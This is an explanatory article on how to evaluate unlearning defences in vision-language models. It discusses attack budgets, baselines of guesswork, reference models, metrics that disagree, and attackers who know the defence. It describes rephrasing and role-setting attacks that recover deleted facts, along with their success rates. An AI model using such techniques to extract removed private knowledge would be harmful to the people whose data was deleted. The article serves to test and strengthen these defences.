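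Sampling 20 answers to one question finds answers that a model gives only occasionally, while sampling one answer to each of 20 wordings finds wordings that the deletion missed. Patil and colleagues' text-only attack used four wordings with five answers each. Comparisons between defences should fix both the number of wordings and the number of answers per wording. If the deployed system would rerun an inference-time rewriter for every attempt, the evaluator should too, because the rewriter may produce a different question each time.

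### Seeing, guessing and remembering

An unlearned model can produce the deleted answer without having remembered it. With the forest photograph, it can simply recognise the trees or guess.

The problem is even clearer in another item, where the photograph shows a cat in a suitcase and the question asks what issue someone would have bringing the suitcase on a plane. The answer to delete is "cat", but the model should still correctly answer neighbouring questions, including "What is the cat doing?" It must therefore still recognise the cat but stop giving it as the answer to the first question. This is a reasonable test of whether an edit can suppress a particular response, but it provides little evidence about whether a private fact has been removed.

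Patil and colleagues don't report how often their attacks would succeed on a model that had never known the answers. Without this baseline, nobody can say how much of the 32.2% success against their rephrasing defence is leaked knowledge. What matters is the excess over the baseline:

$$\text{Excess leakage} = S_{\text{unlearned}} - S_{\text{never knew}}$$

Both terms are attack success rates for the same questions, images and budget. For example, the excess would be about 7 points if a model that never knew the facts scored 25%, and about 30 points if it scored 2%.

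The baseline can be above zero even for answers that seem hard to guess. *Leak@k* includes a news question about the number that would replace 666 on a Polish bus route to Hel. A model trained without the article gave nonsense when it chose the most probable words, but at least one of its 64 sampled answers contained the right number, 669. This may well have been a guess, since nearby bus routes often have similar numbers.

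When a model learned a fact in ordinary training, there is usually no version that never knew it to compare against. A developer can roughly estimate how guessable the answers are by asking another language model for 20 guesses without showing it the photograph. It is better to choose answers that nobody could see in the photograph or easily guess, such as the year a building opened. Singh and colleagues did something similar for text, using questions about little-known history whose answers are specific dates, names and places.

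### Comparing with a retrained model

A developer who teaches a model new facts can also make a reference model that never learned them. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation*, the researchers fine-tuned each original model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images, then trained a reference model the same way but left out the 100 questions in the forget set. They applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates to three vision-language models. None of the unlearning runs used rephrased inputs, and no program rewrote the queries.

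The reference models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly without having trained on them, evidently because other questions and earlier training provided enough information. The correct target for unlearning was therefore about 80%, although many studies treat a lower score on the forget set as better.

Pushing forget-set accuracy much lower usually made the model much worse at the retained questions too. Of the 234 unlearned models, 64 answered fewer than 70% of the retained questions correctly, and their average accuracy on the forget set was 30% to 42%. In tests on LLaVA, training on randomly chosen wrong answers gave the lowest forget-set accuracy at every learning rate. At the highest rate, it also produced the model furthest from the reference model in accuracy on the forget and retained sets. Among the 170 models that still worked reasonably well, lower forget-set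 accuracy usually meant a closer match to the reference.

The team then changed the order of the answer options. Before unlearning, LLaVA answered 99% of the MMBench forget questions correctly in their original order, but only 88% when the options were moved by one or two places. The reference model's accuracy didn't change. Much of what LLaVA had learned was therefore tied to one version of each question, including the position of the answer, and losing that would be weak evidence that it had forgotten the underlying fact.

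To fix this, the researchers retrained LLaVA on several orders of the options and kept the reversed order for testing. The recovery of forgotten answers described earlier (25%, compared with 6% for the reference) appeared only after this change, and only on science questions. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. A developer testing rephrasings should check that the model can answer correctly about a fact under several wordings and pictures before deleting the fact. Otherwise, an attack may fail because the model could never answer that version of the question.

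Reordering options is a very mild rephrasing, since the picture and the wording stay the same. The researchers say that paraphrases and new images would be a stronger test. The experiment also covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, which they acknowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from ordinary training. A sensible compromise is to run the full attack grid on invented facts, where a reference model is available to show how much of the attack's success is guesswork, and again on real facts, to test whether the defence works on knowledge that may be harder to remove.

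### When the metrics disagree

The study is a revised version of a paper from May 2026, *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026). The earlier version compared 36 unlearned LLaVA models on three benchmarks, including UnLOK-VQA, and found that five standard metrics ranked the methods differently:

- Forget accuracy and retain accuracy measure correct answers on the two sets.
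- Membership inference measures how easily an attacker can tell whether an example was in the training data.
- Activation distance compares the model's internal states with those of a reference model.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two models' predicted probabilities.

The average agreement between rankings was only 0.086, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The agreement between forget accuracy and activation distance was −0.26.

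Some disagreement between accuracy and internal similarity is expected, because a model can lose an answer without becoming similar inside to one that never learned it. In the revised study, 132 of the 170 working models moved closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 moved further from it in their internal states. Larger changes to the weights tend to increase that distance whether or not they remove knowledge, so a greater distance doesn't prove that the old knowledge remains.

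MLLMU-Bench, one of the three benchmarks in the earlier comparison, may also have been a poor choice. When the researchers later trained LLaVA on it, the model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions before any unlearning, and the reference model answered 6.2%. With so little knowledge to remove, differences between methods were about as large as the sampling error. The researchers left the benchmark out of the revised study.

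Khan and colleagues originally proposed combining the five metrics into one score. Their revised version recommends reporting each metric and its weight alongside any combined score. This is especially important for membership inference, which had no clear relationship with distance from the reference model. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) similarly found that membership inference metrics for text-only models were good at detecting unlearning but not robust, and warned against relying on them alone.

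None of the five metrics can replace attacking a rephrasing defence. Attack success under unfamiliar rephrasings directly measures whether the model still reveals unlearned knowledge, and the other metrics can help explain a surprising result.

### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed list of attacks tests a defence against an attacker who knows nothing about it. An attacker who knows that the developer used neutral prefixes would try something else. In the grid, the prefixed defence leaks an average of 18.7% across the three attacks, but this attacker would choose the role-setting preface and succeed 26.2% of the time. The highest figure in a row therefore summarises the risk better than the average.

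Even that figure covers only attacks somebody thought to include. In a stronger test, an independent team receives a description of the defence and some practice facts, and develops its own rephrasings. The team must finalise its method before using it on new facts with the agreed budget. If it can keep adjusting its questions to the test facts, the evaluator needs to count every attempt.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation* cites earlier work in which membership attacks that weren't adapted to each example gave a false sense of privacy. Tests of a rephrasing defence could mislead in a similar way, because a wording that recovers one fact may not recover another. If the defence rewrites questions at inference time, the developer should test the complete system against an attacker who knows how the rewriter changes them. The developer should also test the model without the rewriter if an attacker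 might obtain the weights.

A defence that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) designed an unlearning method that stays stable under small changes to a text model's weights, but they caution that this alone doesn't imply resistance to adversarial prompts. Conversely, one model that Singh and colleagues tested leaked only 1% of the deleted facts under unfamiliar paraphrases, but 40% after further training on unrelated facts.

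### Damage to nearby questions

Each row of the grid should also show how much the defence reduces the model's accuracy, because a defence that makes the model refuse everything would pass all the leakage tests. Accuracy matters most on questions related to the deleted fact, and some of these are more closely related to it than others.

UnLOK-VQA's neighbouring images include looser matches to the original scene and closer ones. With the prefixed questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the looser matches and 8.1 on the closer ones, compared with 5.8 and 6.0 for plain fact erasure. The extra drop on closer matches might be chance, but the averages of 6.6 and 5.9 may understate the difference between the two methods. Separating the image sets is more clearly useful for the max-entropy defence, which lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on looser matches and 18.0 on closer ones.

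The choice between average and worst case matters here too. Singh and colleagues checked whether JensUn's standard answer, "No idea", had spread to 400 related questions. Of 4,000 answers, 4.2% were refusals or garbled refusals, but 11.8% of the questions got such an answer under at least one of their ten wordings. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions on topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. Most users ask a question once, so the average is a fair measure of inconvenience, while the worst case shows how many questions are affected.

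The evaluator should also apply the defence's own rephrasings to harmless questions. If a developer deletes "forest" using questions that begin "The following is a blogpost", the model may learn to answer any question badly after that sentence. Prefixed questions would then leak less, but the usual damage tests would not detect the problem, because UnLOK-VQA's neighbouring questions have no prefix. The evaluator could detect it by asking "Is this an outdoor activity?" with and without the prefix. For an inference-time rewriter, the equivalent test is to run the neighbouring questions through the rewriter and count how many the model no longer answers correctly.
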